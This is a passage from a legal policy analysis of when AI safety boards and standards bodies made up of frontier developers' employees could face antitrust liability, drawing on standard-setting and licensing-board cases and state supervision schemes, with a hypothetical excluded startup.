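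A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before tripling. The jury accepted that Allied Tube was partly motivated by a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but found that it had unreasonably restrained trade by packing the meeting. A sincere concern about safety did not excuse Allied Tube, and it would not have given North Carolina's dentists immunity either.

Allied Tube claimed Noerr-Pennington immunity. It argued that states relied on the code and lacked the expertise to question it, so influencing the association was the best way to influence the law. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the argument had some force but rejected it by seven votes to two, calling the case "close to the line." The association had no official authority, and many of its members could profit from restricting competition. Allied Tube had also organized the vote that made the decision, rather than just trying to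 persuade an independent decision-maker.

The Court limited its holding to cases where someone with an economic interest "exercises decisionmaking authority" in a private association of market participants. Allied Tube could still have argued its case to the association with accurate evidence, or lobbied the states directly. About two dozen states, including California, New York and Texas, supported Indian Head, so some governments that relied on private codes evidently did not want the writers of those codes to be exempt from antitrust law.

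Justice White predicted in dissent that experts would stay away from private standard-setting, because even a manufacturer that argued honestly against a dangerous product might have to defend its motives before a jury. More than 400 private organizations wrote codes, and legislatures trusted them because their members designed, made and sold the products. The majority answered that many of these organizations consisted of experts with no economic interest in suppressing competition.

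That answer is less reassuring for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. But White's worry applies much more to members who vote than to members who only give evidence. An AI standards body could let developers' engineers explain a test's weaknesses but let only people without a stake vote, though it might have trouble finding enough such people with the expertise to understand the engineers.

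### What Congress changed in 2004

Standard-setting organizations worried about paying triple damages for their members' misconduct. According to the Department of Justice, Congress concluded that this threat was making them restrict their work. Congress responded with the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, which extended a law protecting research and production joint ventures to cover these organizations.

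The FTC explains that the Act requires courts to judge an organization's development of standards under the rule of reason and sets special rules for attorneys' fees. The Act also protects an organization from triple damages if it files a notice with the government within 90 days of starting a project. Venable (2004) pointed out that this protection applies to the organization that files. That organization can still lose a lawsuit and have to pay for the actual harm.

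The Act does not protect the companies and people who take part in the organization's work. If it had been in force in 1971, ASME might have avoided triple damages by filing a notice, but McDonnell & Miller would not have been protected. Nor would the Act have protected Allied Tube, which was only a member of the association. A frontier developer that packed a vote on an AI standard today would also be unprotected.

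The Act covers only bodies that develop "voluntary consensus standards" through an open process with a balance of interests, due process and a chance to appeal. A forum with only frontier developers as members would have difficulty showing balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would be more likely to qualify. The Business Software Alliance noted in its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that a committee ISO shares with another international body had already published more than 20 AI standards.

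### Auditors that developers pay

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency can suspend an independent verification organization (IVO) but has no express power to reverse the IVO's assessment of a particular model, so state-action immunity probably won't cover that assessment.

An independent verification organization (IVO) usually won't need antitrust immunity. If a developer hires an IVO and fails its assessment, the developer may lose customers, but nobody has agreed to restrain trade. However, an IVO that is paid by the developer and wants repeat business may be too lenient, which could endanger the public without violating the Sherman Act.

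The risk is greater when the IVO's opinion affects its client's competitors. Suppose a developer that pays an IVO for regular assessments has a rival that lets customers download its models. The developer asks one of the IVO's reviewers whether a downloadable model could ever meet the IVO's security criteria, and both want the answer to drive customers away from the rival. The reviewer replies with a letter saying that no downloadable model could, and the developer's sales staff show it to hospitals. Hydrolevel was harmed in a very similar way, and the IVO could be liable even if its managers knew nothing about the letter.

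SB 813 bans payments that depend on an assessment's results, but the developer in this example paid only for assessments of its own models. The agency could still treat the exchange as a conflict of interest and suspend the IVO. The state's involvement might make the letter more harmful because, as the Business Software Alliance warned, a state designation can convey credibility to customers and courts. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a hospital may not read it.

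IVOs could also face antitrust liability for cooperating with each other. If they agreed on what to charge, they would be fixing prices like any other competitors. Agreeing on a common test might help customers compare results, but a court would ask whether the IVOs had chosen the test to exclude a cheaper auditor. The 2004 Act would give an IVO little protection for a test it had developed privately, because such a test is not a voluntary consensus standard.

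### Copying an industry standard into law

Suppose a forum of several frontier developers writes a safety standard that includes the $10 million test, and a state legislature copies the standard into a statute. The statute is an act of the state, so it needs neither clear articulation nor active supervision. Noerr-Pennington immunity protects the developers' lobbying for the statute, even if they hoped it would exclude startups.

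The statute does not protect everything that happened before it passed or in other states. Insurers and hospitals might have started refusing untested models as soon as the forum published its standard. The damages in *Allied Tube* were for this kind of harm. Private testing laboratories normally would not list products that did not meet the electrical code, and many insurers and contractors avoided such products. Indian Head recovered profits it had lost because of the code's influence on the market, including in places that still permitted plastic conduit. It did not seek damages for governments' adoption of the code, although 25 states and the District of Columbia had copied it word for word.

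If the statute requires companies to follow the 2026 edition of the forum's standard, legislators have chosen that text, even if they understood little of it. But if it requires whatever edition is current, the developers can change the law next year by amending their own document. Nobody in the government would have decided to impose that change, so the forum would need active supervision for it, much as California's wine producers did. Legislators may be tempted to require the current edition because AI changes quickly.

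An agency could instead adopt each new edition, provided state law clearly articulates a policy of displacing competition. Illinois's requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted" practices is more like the open-ended statute.

### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

The people who write a voluntary standard may never need antitrust immunity. A company can ignore the standard and try to convince customers that its product is good anyway. Good standards also help competition, for example by letting a hospital compare models from unfamiliar companies. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized these benefits, and most lower courts have judged product standards under the rule of reason. A standard that is lawful under that test doesn't need immunity. SB 813's standards seem to be voluntary in this sense, because the bill makes audits voluntary and creates no liability merely for failing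 to follow a standard.

But ASME's boiler code was also advisory, and a manufacturer whose product did not meet it was at a great disadvantage. The Business Software Alliance argued that SB 813 could have a similar effect through the courts. Because an audit can be relevant in a lawsuit over harm, companies might buy audits to protect themselves until having one became "a de facto expectation." The alliance asked the legislature to specify that declining an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The final law does not include that provision, and a lawyer could still ask a jury why a company had declined one.

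The pressure would have been much stronger under the bill's original plan, which made certification a defense to most injury claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) pointed out that people who cannot be sued have less reason to be careful. They also have a strong reason to buy whatever gives them that protection.

Government purchasing could have the same effect. A state might leave audits voluntary but refuse to buy AI systems from companies that had not been audited. For a startup that sells mostly to schools and public hospitals, an audit would then be close to a legal requirement.

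Hydrolevel and Indian Head both won cases about voluntary codes, so calling an AI standard voluntary does not protect the people who write it. But a startup might find it harder to recover its losses as the government relies on the standard more officially. If the state's purchasing office requires the test, the developers can argue that the harm came from a government decision they were free to lobby for, as the coal companies did in *Pennington*. The startup would have a stronger claim for lost sales to private hospitals and insurers that chose to rely on the standard.

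## What a plaintiff must prove once immunity is lost

A board that loses state-action immunity becomes an ordinary antitrust defendant, and it may still win. Many of the rulings since 2015 went no further than the question of immunity. North Carolina's dental board went through a full trial, so the FTC's decision against it is the best guide to what happens after immunity is lost. A private plaintiff has to prove that the defendants agreed to restrain trade, that the restraint unreasonably harmed competition, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

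Suppose a state gives five of the nine seats on an AI safety board to employees of five competing frontier developers. The five employees and one other member outvote the remaining three to ban the sale of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power unless it has a certificate, which costs $10 million. A startup whose model is over the threshold cannot pay, so it cancels its launch in the state and loses $40 million in profits. No state official reviewed the rule, and a court has refused to treat it as immune. The startup's chances of winning an antitrust suit have to be inferred from cases about dentists, engineers and football teams.

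### Whether the members of one board can conspire

An agreement between two officers of the same company usually doesn't count as a conspiracy under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The company is a single business, and its officers have to agree on a price before it can charge one. Board members could make the same argument, since a board is a single legal body.

The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that argument in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010). In 1963 the teams of the National Football League formed a company to license their names and logos. It licensed several hat makers until December 2000, when the teams voted to allow exclusive licenses. Reebok then received a ten-year exclusive license for all the teams' headwear. American Needle, one of the hat makers, lost its license and sued. The league argued that its teams were a single enterprise, and a federal appeals court agreed, partly because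 no team can play a football game by itself.

The justices unanimously reversed. They asked whether the agreement had joined "independent centers of decisionmaking," regardless of its legal form. Each team was a separately owned business, and the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts were two possible suppliers of logos to a hat maker. The teams' need to cooperate might make some of their agreements reasonable, but it did not make the teams one business.

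Commissioner Rosch applied the same test to dentists in his 2011 opinion for a unanimous FTC, *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*. The board's dentists still ran their own practices, so they remained potential competitors, as the board's lawyer appeared to concede. They also had money at stake. One member earned more than $75,000 from whitening while serving on the board, and another earned more than $40,000. The Fourth Circuit upheld this finding in 2013. The dentists' shared wish to expel the kiosks did not make them a single actor, because the members of every cartel share some interest.

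The FTC also had to prove that the board members had actually agreed to act together, not just that they were able to conspire. Much of the evidence came from the board's own meetings. In February 2007 it voted to write to the cosmetology board, in August it directed its staff to write to two manufacturers, and late in the year it voted unanimously to write to mall operators. Its case officers also sent similar letters for years, and the board never disowned the letters. The FTC did not have to prove that the dentists had identical motives. Rosch, citing earlier Fourth Circuit cases, noted that a person who reluctantly goes along with an illegal scheme can still be part of it.

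The startup could easily prove that the AI board's members acted together, because the board recorded a vote. Proving that the five employees are separate economic actors would be a little harder, because an engineer on the AI board may only draw a salary, while a dentist on North Carolina's board owned a practice. But the five employers are rivals, and *American Needle* requires courts to look at how the parties actually operate. If the engineers own shares in their employers or consult them before voting, a court would probably find that the vote joined five competing businesses. An engineer who owns no shares and takes no instructions would have a better argument against that finding.

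### Which members are responsible

The most useful ruling on individual members is the Ninth Circuit's *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Tippins* (2022). It came from SmileDirectClub's second dispute, this one in California, where eight of the dental board's fifteen members were practicing dentists. The company and a dentist who worked with it sued sixteen named people connected with the board, but not the board itself, alleging a campaign of statewide raids, false statements and a retaliatory disciplinary case.

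The trial judge found no active supervision and refused immunity, but dismissed the antitrust claim because the investigation was consistent with the board's regulatory purpose. The appeals court reversed in part, reasoning that excusing conduct because it falls within a board's powers would give the members "a free pass" after they failed to qualify for immunity. Board members can therefore violate the Sherman Act even when they use powers the state gave them. The North Carolina case had not settled this point, because the dentists had no authority to send the orders they sent. It matters for the AI board because the board's statute may well let it require certificates.

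The Ninth Circuit then kept the dentists in the case because they governed the board and stood to gain from what it allegedly did. It dropped five other members because the complaint alleged only that they had seats on the board. It also kept an investigator, the executive director and a member of the enforcement committee, although none was a dental professional, because they had allegedly helped carry out the campaign.

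The court decided only whether the complaint was good enough to proceed. The defendants had not argued that they were a single entity, so the court did not consider the question in *American Needle*. It also did not review the denial of immunity, according to Justia's *Jeffrey Sulitzer v. Joseph Tippins* (2022). Davis (2022) reported in *SmileDirect Opposes Dental Board’s Attempt to Delay Trial* that the two sides were still arguing that October over whether to delay the case.

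On the AI board, the three members who voted no should be able to get the startup's claims against them dismissed early. The outsider who voted yes has a weaker case for dismissal. That member has no stake in the market, but voting for the rule goes beyond holding a seat on the board. If the outsider knew that the certificate would keep small companies out and still voted for it on safety grounds, the Fourth Circuit's cases on reluctant participants might be enough to keep the outsider in the suit.

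### What counts as harm to competition

The FTC did not claim that the dentists' conduct was illegal per se. It used the rule of reason, which allows a plaintiff to show harm in three ways:

- A "quick look": the restraint is so obviously harmful that the defendant must justify it without a detailed study of the market.
- Indirect proof: the defendant has market power, and the restraint is of a kind that tends to reduce competition.
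- Direct proof: prices rose, output fell or customers lost something they wanted.

Any of the three would have been enough, but Rosch went through them all. The quick look was easy because the board had expelled a cheaper and popular group of competitors. The board's own economist testified that the likely effect on supply and prices was "Econ 101." The board had market power because it could keep competitors out. There was also direct proof, since customers could no longer get their teeth whitened at a mall or salon, and both sides' economists agreed that prices had gone up. They disagreed about how much, and neither had measured the increase because the data did not exist. The FTC did not think a precise figure was necessary.

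The startup probably could not win on a quick look. Its board has not banned small developers outright, and a certificate open to anyone who pays might improve the market, so a judge would want to know more before condemning the requirement. Indirect proof looks more promising. The board can keep any large model out of the state, which is the sort of power the dental board had, and a $10 million fee is a much greater burden for a startup than for the companies whose employees voted for it.

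The startup could find it difficult to prove harm directly, because it never launched and nobody knows how many customers it would have won. Rosch faced a milder version of this problem and quoted a ruling against Microsoft in which the court did not require proof of actual harm from the exclusion of an emerging rival. The startup could cite the same reasoning, though Microsoft was a monopolist.

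The startup would also have a harder case to prove than the FTC did. The Fourth Circuit gave some deference to the FTC's judgment about which practices are unfair, but a private company gets no such deference. The FTC also did not have to prove that any particular kiosk had lost money, whereas the startup would have to show that the certificate, rather than a weak product or a shortage of investors, cost it the $40 million.

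### Whether safety can justify the rule

Once a plaintiff has shown harm, the defendants must justify their conduct. Safety is the obvious justification for an AI board, but the Supreme Court has been hostile to it. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that the lowest bidder might design something dangerous. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had assumed in the Sherman Act that competition improves safety along with everything else. The justices wrote that exempting every seller whose product or work might be dangerous would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

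Eight years later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court took the same view of dentists who had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers. The dentists said that insurers might misread the x-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. They also said that insurers who read x-rays were practicing dentistry without a license. The Court answered that competitors may not conspire to prevent a practice even if it is illegal.

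North Carolina's board argued that these cases involved private groups, while it was a state agency protecting the public. Rosch saw no difference, since the safety defense had failed because it had nothing to do with competition, no matter who raised it. The board's good faith was no defense either.

The FTC added that the board could not have proved its safety claim anyway. The board had four reports of injury over several years from teeth whitening, which people had used more than a million times in two decades. Nobody had investigated or medically documented two of the reports, and a third involved an infection unrelated to whitening. The board also sent its first letter in January 2006, two years before the first injury complaint. Judge Keenan considered the safety evidence stronger than the FTC did, but the Fourth Circuit majority upheld the FTC on these facts. Because the evidence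 was so weak, the majority did not need to decide whether the board could have won with better evidence.

The Supreme Court was more receptive in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). A dentists' association had in effect stopped its members from advertising most discounts or making any claims about quality. The FTC condemned the rules after a quick look, but the Court said they needed closer examination. Patients know much less than dentists, so restrictions on misleading advertisements might help them choose and make the market work better. The Court decided only that the rules' harm was not obvious, and did not rule that they were lawful.

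A safety rule's best defense is that it may increase competition by helping buyers judge unfamiliar products. A hospital cannot easily tell whether a new company's model will leak patients' records, so it may refuse to buy it. If a certificate reliably identified models that protect those records, the hospital might buy more AI, and from more companies. Antitrust law recognizes that as a benefit to competition. The dental board's economist similarly suggested that customers might whiten their teeth more if they thought the market was safer, but the board had no evidence that fear was keeping anybody away. An AI board would need evidence that safety concerns were keeping buyers away, preferably from before it voted on the rule.

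The defense has two problems. First, hospitals can read a certificate even if uncertified models are allowed, so the board would have to explain why a label was not enough. Second, a ban may be most useful for protecting people who bought nothing, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped carry out. Protecting them is a very good reason for a law, but it is not a benefit to competition. *Professional Engineers* seems to rule it out as a defense, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer.

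The Ninth Circuit may have left boards a little more room to justify their acts. It wrote in *Tippins* that a board's acts could be illegal if their harm to competition outweighed their "legitimate regulatory justifications." Read literally, that means a court should weigh a board's regulatory reasons, including safety, instead of refusing to hear them. A board in California would quote that sentence, even though it is only one sentence in a ruling about a complaint and is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's cases.

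In the startup's case, the five employees would probably lose if they argued only that large models are dangerous. They would have a reasonable chance of winning if they could show that customers distrusted uncertified models, that the certificate resolved this distrust, and that a cheaper certificate would not have.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The FTC (2011) ordered the dental board to stop but did not order it to pay anyone. The board could still investigate kiosks and take them to court. It could also warn a kiosk that it might be breaking the law, as long as it included a notice that the board had no power to order the kiosk to stop. A similar order against the AI board would end enforcement of the certificate rule but would not recover the startup's $40 million.

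To recover that money, the startup has to bring its own suit and name defendants other than the AI board. Sovereign immunity, which comes mainly from the Eleventh Amendment, protected the Texas Medical Board from George Allibone and would also keep the startup from recovering money from the AI board. But the AI board has lost the state-action immunity that blocked Allibone's request for an injunction, so the startup could get an order letting it sell its model next year.

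The startup could instead sue the six members who voted for the rule, seeking damages from them personally. Triple damages would turn its $40 million loss into a $120 million claim, plus legal fees. Antitrust conspirators are normally each liable for the whole amount, so one engineer on the board could in principle owe all of it. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute.

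It is unclear how likely board members are to be held personally liable for damages. SmileDirectClub sued California's board members for damages in *Tippins*. Wilson, Watson and Batalden (2022) concluded from that case, in *Antitrust Actions Against State Regulatory Boards Are Becoming More Common*, that members who compete in the market can be personally liable, but the court had only let the claims continue. In Georgia, a judge dismissed the same company's claims for compensatory damages against that state's board members. The Supreme Court left the question of personal liability open in 2015.

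A state can promise to pay for board members' defense and any damages, which may also help it recruit them. North Carolina law entitled dental board members to a defense by the state attorney general, as Judge Keenan noted in her Fourth Circuit concurrence. Such a promise shifts the cost to taxpayers but doesn't make the board's rule lawful. Members would also want to know whether it covers triple damages.

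The startup's lawyers might prefer to sue the five developers, which can afford $120 million and have no Eleventh Amendment protection. They would need evidence that the companies took part, for example by telling their employees how to vote. Without it, a judge could dismiss the claim, as happened with Uber's first complaint against the St. Louis cab companies. The developers would also argue that they had only lobbied the board. That defense is weaker when a company's own employee casts one of the deciding votes, and it failed for the steel conduit makers in *Allied Tube*.

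### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers who paid more because of the certificate rule could also sue, and some AI customers have already brought an antitrust case. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this will make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

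The alleged agreement took place mostly in public, on a single day. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the plaintiffs' lawyers are likely to quote him.

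According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Noerr-Pennington immunity would probably defeat a claim based on those requests. The plaintiffs will struggle to prove an agreement, because four executives might each say independently that a slowdown is a good idea without promising each other to slow down. The startup has much better evidence of an agreement, because employees of its five competitors voted for a binding rule in the same meeting.

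As far as public reports show, the suit's claims are still untested in court, and no judge has certified the class. Even if it fails, it shows that an AI board should expect challenges from customers as well as from excluded companies. Millions of people pay for these services, so a small loss to each could add up to a large claim.

### Changing one fact at a time

On the original facts, the startup would probably prove an agreement and harm to competition, and the case would depend on the safety justification and on who can be made to pay. Each row below changes only one fact.

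| Changed fact | Does it alter the outcome? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All five employees work for the same developer | Probably | People in one company usually cannot conspire with each other |
| The employees sincerely believe the startup's model is dangerous | No | Good faith is not a defense |
| The statute expressly allows the board to require certificates | No, unless the state also supervises the board | Valid powers do not excuse a restraint that lacks immunity |
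| Twenty other small companies get certificates and prices keep falling | Probably | The startup lost money, but competition may not have suffered |
| The rule exempts models already on sale | It makes liability more likely | The exemption helps the five employers and is hard to explain by safety |
| Companies may sell uncertified models if they say so | Probably | Customers get the information and keep the choice |
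| The startup could have paid but decided not to | It may reduce or defeat the damages | The startup's own decision may have caused the loss |

The first change makes the board harder to attack under section 1, even though a board on which one developer holds five seats seems more dangerous than one on which five rivals share them. The startup would have to show that the outsider who voted yes had joined the developer's plan, or use section 2 of the Sherman Act, which applies to a company acting alone only if it monopolizes a market or threatens to. The FTC might have an easier time under section 5 of its own statute.

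## How states can use industry expertise and keep immunity

A state could avoid a lawsuit like the startup's by keeping the AI industry off its safety board, but the board might then have nobody who understood the models it regulated. A state can use developers' knowledge without giving them control of the market in four ways. It can give industry a minority of the board's seats, have industry advise an agency, put an industry-led board under a supervisor, or leave the decision to the legislature. Several states have tried supervised boards with doctors, nurses and pharmacists since 2015, and their records give some idea of how burdensome supervision is.

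### The dispute over expertise

Frontier developers know things that a state can't easily find out, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, which safeguards failed, and how much a serious test costs to run. A board without that knowledge might require an expensive test that still misses the danger. Experts may refuse to serve on the board if excluded companies can sue them personally, though a state can reduce that worry by paying for their defense.

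The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge AI standards. That objection applies to any small board, even one made up entirely of engineers from frontier developers, because an engineer who builds language models may know nothing about hospitals or power grids. The Chamber preferred large standards organizations, so its objection does not support giving developers more seats.

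Supporters of SB 813 thought the state needed outside experts mainly to apply its standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted two of them in its hearing analysis. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised a "division of labor" in which the commission would set standards and independent auditors would apply them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, wanted the state to choose outcomes such as safety and privacy, with accredited experts verifying whether AI systems achieved them. Neither plan requires giving developers a vote, though the version of the bill that both groups supported reserved two seats for AI businesses.

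In a June 2026 policy framework, which the committee also quoted, the frontier developer Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators with no financial interest in a developer see its unredacted risk reports, use its most capable models and question its staff. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it may be able to afford compliance costs that smaller companies can't. But its proposal could give outsiders much of the knowledge they lack, which weakens the claim that only developers' employees can know enough to regulate developers.

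Oklahoma had a similar argument over its licensing boards. LOFT, the legislature's fiscal oversight office, proposed putting the boards under a central authority that could overrule them. The agencies worried about losing industry expertise, and LOFT replied that the state could keep it under the new structure. This was only a prediction, but it seems right, because an engineer doesn't need a vote to share what they know about a model. However, officials may not be able to tell good advice from self-serving advice, and that difficulty affects all four designs.

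### A minority of seats

A nine-member board that decides by simple majority can include two industry members if the statute keeps the quorum at five even when seats are empty. The statute should also bar the other seven members from working for AI companies or owning large stakes in them. The board would then probably not need active supervision.

This design requires no second office and adds no delay, but the state has to find seven outsiders who understand AI, have no stake in it and will attend meetings. States have had trouble filling such seats even on boards for midwives. An AI board might have to pay its outsiders something close to a salary and hire a few engineers who report to them. Otherwise the outsiders could get used to deferring to the two industry members, who would then control the board in practice.

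A stricter version could follow Ohio law. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Actions reviewed by common sense initiative office*, which took effect in 2018, a board's action is exempt from state review if a statute bars members from the affected industry from hearing, considering or deciding it. That protects the decision but loses the engineers' expertise, because they would have to leave whenever the board discussed a test.

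### Advice to an agency

In the final version of SB 813, California chose to have engineers advise the officials who make the decisions. The state has to name the officials, make sure they have no stake in AI, and set out in a statute its policy of displacing competition. It should also have the officials explain in writing why they accepted or rejected the advice.

Most of the cost is in salaries. An agency that can't run its own tests has to trust someone else's results, and developers can pay far more than a state for people who can run them. Hiring a university laboratory for particular rules would be cheaper than keeping a large permanent staff. There is little extra delay because no second body has to approve the agency's decision.

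The advice may be misleading even if everything in it is true. Engineers could describe the benefits of an expensive test without mentioning a cheaper one their own company uses. A legal duty to disclose would help. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft federal Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to give licensed auditors timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. A state agency with similar powers would depend less on what the engineers chose to say.

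An agency might keep its immunity even if its officials signed whatever the engineers drafted, but an industry-led board would probably lose its immunity if its supervisor were equally careless.

### A board under a supervisor

A state that wants industry to lead the board has to appoint a disinterested supervisor. Oklahoma appointed one within five months of the 2015 ruling. Governor Mary Fallin's *Executive Order 2015-33* (2015) required boards with a majority of market participants to send all their proposed licensing decisions and prohibitions to the attorney general. The boards had to follow any change the attorney general recommended, and members who refused could lose their seats.

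The Oklahoma Attorney General reviewed many decisions at first. A letter from the Oklahoma Attorney General (2016) about a doctor's license is numbered 733, while the office's *Oklahoma Board of Nursing (2024-46A)* (2024), issued that November, is numbered 46. If the office numbers its letters in order each year, its reviews fell from more than 700 decisions a year to about 50. Governor Kevin Stitt's *Executive Order 2019-17* (2019) probably caused much of the drop by exempting decisions that the license holder had agreed to, that followed a criminal conviction, or that imposed only a fine or further education.

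Boards differed on how much the delay mattered. Hardzinski (2016) reported in *Oklahoma's Licensing Boards Agree To More Attorney General Oversight* that, a year after Fallin's order, a state senator had heard few complaints and one board director thought a little more time was worth it to avoid a million-dollar lawsuit. But an official of the osteopathic board told NonDoc, in *Doctor discipline*, that the board could not stop a physician from practicing on the day it voted to revoke the physician's license, because the attorney general had to review the decision first. An AI board might face the same wait when it wanted to withdraw a dangerous model. The state could let the board issue a short emergency order, but nobody would have supervised that order.

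Oklahoma's review may also be too shallow. The 2016 letter concluded that the medical board had "adequate support" for believing that its action advanced state policy, which sounds like the deferential check by Texas judges that Pitman found insufficient. In *Executive Order 2023-13*, Stitt (2023) asked for a "substantive review" but dropped the threat of removal. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Board Supervisory Letters* page gives the aim as keeping actions consistent with a board's "statutory authority," which sounds like a check on legality. The 2019 order had expired by the time Stitt replaced it, so supervision that relies on an executive order can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Nine years after Fallin's order, LOFT (2024) still listed antitrust liability among the problems of Oklahoma's 37 licensing boards.

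Mississippi gave the work of supervising boards to a commission of its governor, secretary of state and attorney general, or people they choose. The Mississippi Code requires boards to submit new rules to the commission before the rules take effect, but the commission doesn't supervise the discipline of individuals. *Tackle the Tape* (Watson, 2023), an award nomination, lists Secretary of State Michael Watson's votes on 82 board proposals from August 2020 to August 2022. He voted yes on 76, no on four and abstained on two. The four he opposed included rules on pharmacy by video link and on the emergency practice of nursing. One member's votes do not show how many proposals the commission rejected. By July 2024 the Mississippi Secretary of State had counted 124 votes.

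On June 7, 2021, the commission voted on 20 proposals, 12 from the medical board and eight from the pharmacy board. Its three elected officials could not have studied all of those at one meeting, so any real review depended on their staff. The same day, the commission began requiring boards to assess how proposed rules would affect businesses and consumers. Watson listed no votes between late August 2020 and mid-March 2021, although the commission is supposed to meet every quarter. A rule for testing AI models could be outdated after such a delay. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2630* (2024) would have required the commission to act on what boards submitted, but it died in committee.

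Watson also found eight organizations outside the government, including the Heritage Foundation and Americans for Prosperity, that agreed to help review the existing rules of all 29 licensing boards by 2029. The first three boards alone had 1,719 requirements. These groups aren't market participants, but several campaign for less regulation. An AI supervisor who hired only researchers with firm views about AI risk would have a similar problem.

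Louisiana wrote the most careful statute, after the FTC rejected the state's rushed supervision of its appraisers. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Department of Justice Occupational Licensing Review Program*, passed in 2021, the state's Department of Justice reviews the substance of a proposed rule, can obtain the information it needs, and explains its decision in writing. The board proposing the rule must submit the public's comments and its replies. The Louisiana Board of Pharmacy submitted one project on July 17, 2025, and the department approved it nine weeks later. The department's list of 29 letters about the pharmacy board's rules since 2022 gives their subjects but not their outcomes.

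The program is voluntary, and a participating board pays at most $10 a year per license holder. A board that licenses thousands of pharmacists could contribute a useful amount. A board that regulated ten AI developers would owe at most $100 a year, so the state would have to pay for the review itself.

Ohio's Common Sense Initiative office reviews a board's action only if the board or an affected person refers it. The referral stops the action until the office decides, and the action is void if the office disapproves. A startup can use this process to challenge a testing rule cheaply. State law also requires most antitrust plaintiffs to use it before suing, although a federal court might not consider itself bound by that requirement. But a rule that nobody refers goes unsupervised. The office also asks whether the state's policy is a "pretext" for anticompetitive conduct, so a needlessly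 expensive test might survive review if the developers on the board sincerely believed in it.

Georgia has the simplest arrangement. Lawmakers cited the 2015 ruling in the *Georgia Professional Regulation Reform Act*, and state law requires the governor to approve or veto each rule in writing. People can also challenge a board's action using a form from the Governor's Office of Planning and Budget. But SmileDirectClub's lawsuit showed that a governor's signature may not prove that anyone considered the rule.

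Most of these laws would not automatically cover an AI board:

| State | Reviewer | When review happens | Would it cover an AI board's testing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Governor | Before a rule takes effect | Only if the board counts as a professional licensing board |
| Louisiana | State Department of Justice | Before a rule is final, if the board has joined the program | Only if the board issues licenses or registrations |
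| Mississippi | Commission of three elected officials or their designees | Before a rule takes effect | Only if the board counts as an occupational licensing board |
| Ohio | Common Sense Initiative office | After a referral | Yes, if even one member belongs to the regulated industry |
| Oklahoma | Attorney general | Before a decision other than a rule | No, the order leaves rules to the governor and legislature |

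### When the supervisor knows only what developers say

A supervisor could have every power on Kennedy's list and still be unable to judge a test for frontier models. If the engineers who wrote the rule are the only people who can explain it, the supervisor's written reasons may just repeat theirs. A court might see a long document and wrongly assume the supervisor had reviewed the rule.

Lawyers may be the wrong people to supervise a board alone. According to slides for an Oklahoma Senate study (2024), the attorney general's lawyers who advise boards "do not make policy or determine outcomes." That is proper for legal advisers, but a supervisor has to decide whether a policy is worth its effect on competition. To judge an AI rule, the supervisor probably needs at least one engineer on its own staff and enough money to run an independent test.

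The excluded startup can also inform the supervisor, at little cost to the state. It has a strong reason to find flaws in a test that the developers have a reason to hide. It may also exaggerate, so the supervisor shouldn't simply believe it. But a supervisor who hears from both sides can ask the developers questions that an official working alone might not think of.

A state that builds this much capacity may not need the industry-led board, because an office that understands a rule well enough to change it could also write the rule, with advice from the engineers. Supervision makes most sense where the state already has a board and doesn't want to abolish it. For a state without an AI board, having industry experts advise an agency would usually cost less and carry less antitrust risk than creating one.

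### Decision by the legislature

The legislature can also impose the restriction itself by specifying in a statute which models companies may not sell. This protects the state from antitrust suits at least as well as any other design.

Legislation is slow, though. Two years passed between the Texas medical board's face-to-face rule and the statute that replaced it. The Alliance for Secure AI warned that technical requirements in a statute could become obsolete before anyone had to follow them. Legislators also need expert staff as much as an agency does. Without them, they might copy a bill drafted by frontier developers, and the resulting law would be immune from antitrust challenge even if it kept every startup out for no good reason.

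A legislature could reduce these problems by deciding only the question that matters most for competition, which is whether to exclude some sellers. It might ban the sale of models that give substantial help to people making biological weapons, and authorize an agency to exclude any model that fails a test for that ability. Because elected officials would have chosen the exclusion, the law would help meet the clear articulation requirement, and the agency could still update the test every few months. If the law expired after three years, legislators would have to look at the results before renewing it.

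### A review file for a testing rule

Suppose that a state has an industry-led AI board anyway, and the board proposes to ban the sale of any advanced model that hasn't passed a $10 million test. A technology commissioner with no stake in AI has 90 days to approve, veto or change the rule. The details here are invented, but a court would want to see a file something like this:

1. The board's proposal and vote, with a statement of where each member works and what shares they own.
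2. The part of the statute in which the legislature allows the state to keep unsafe models off the market.
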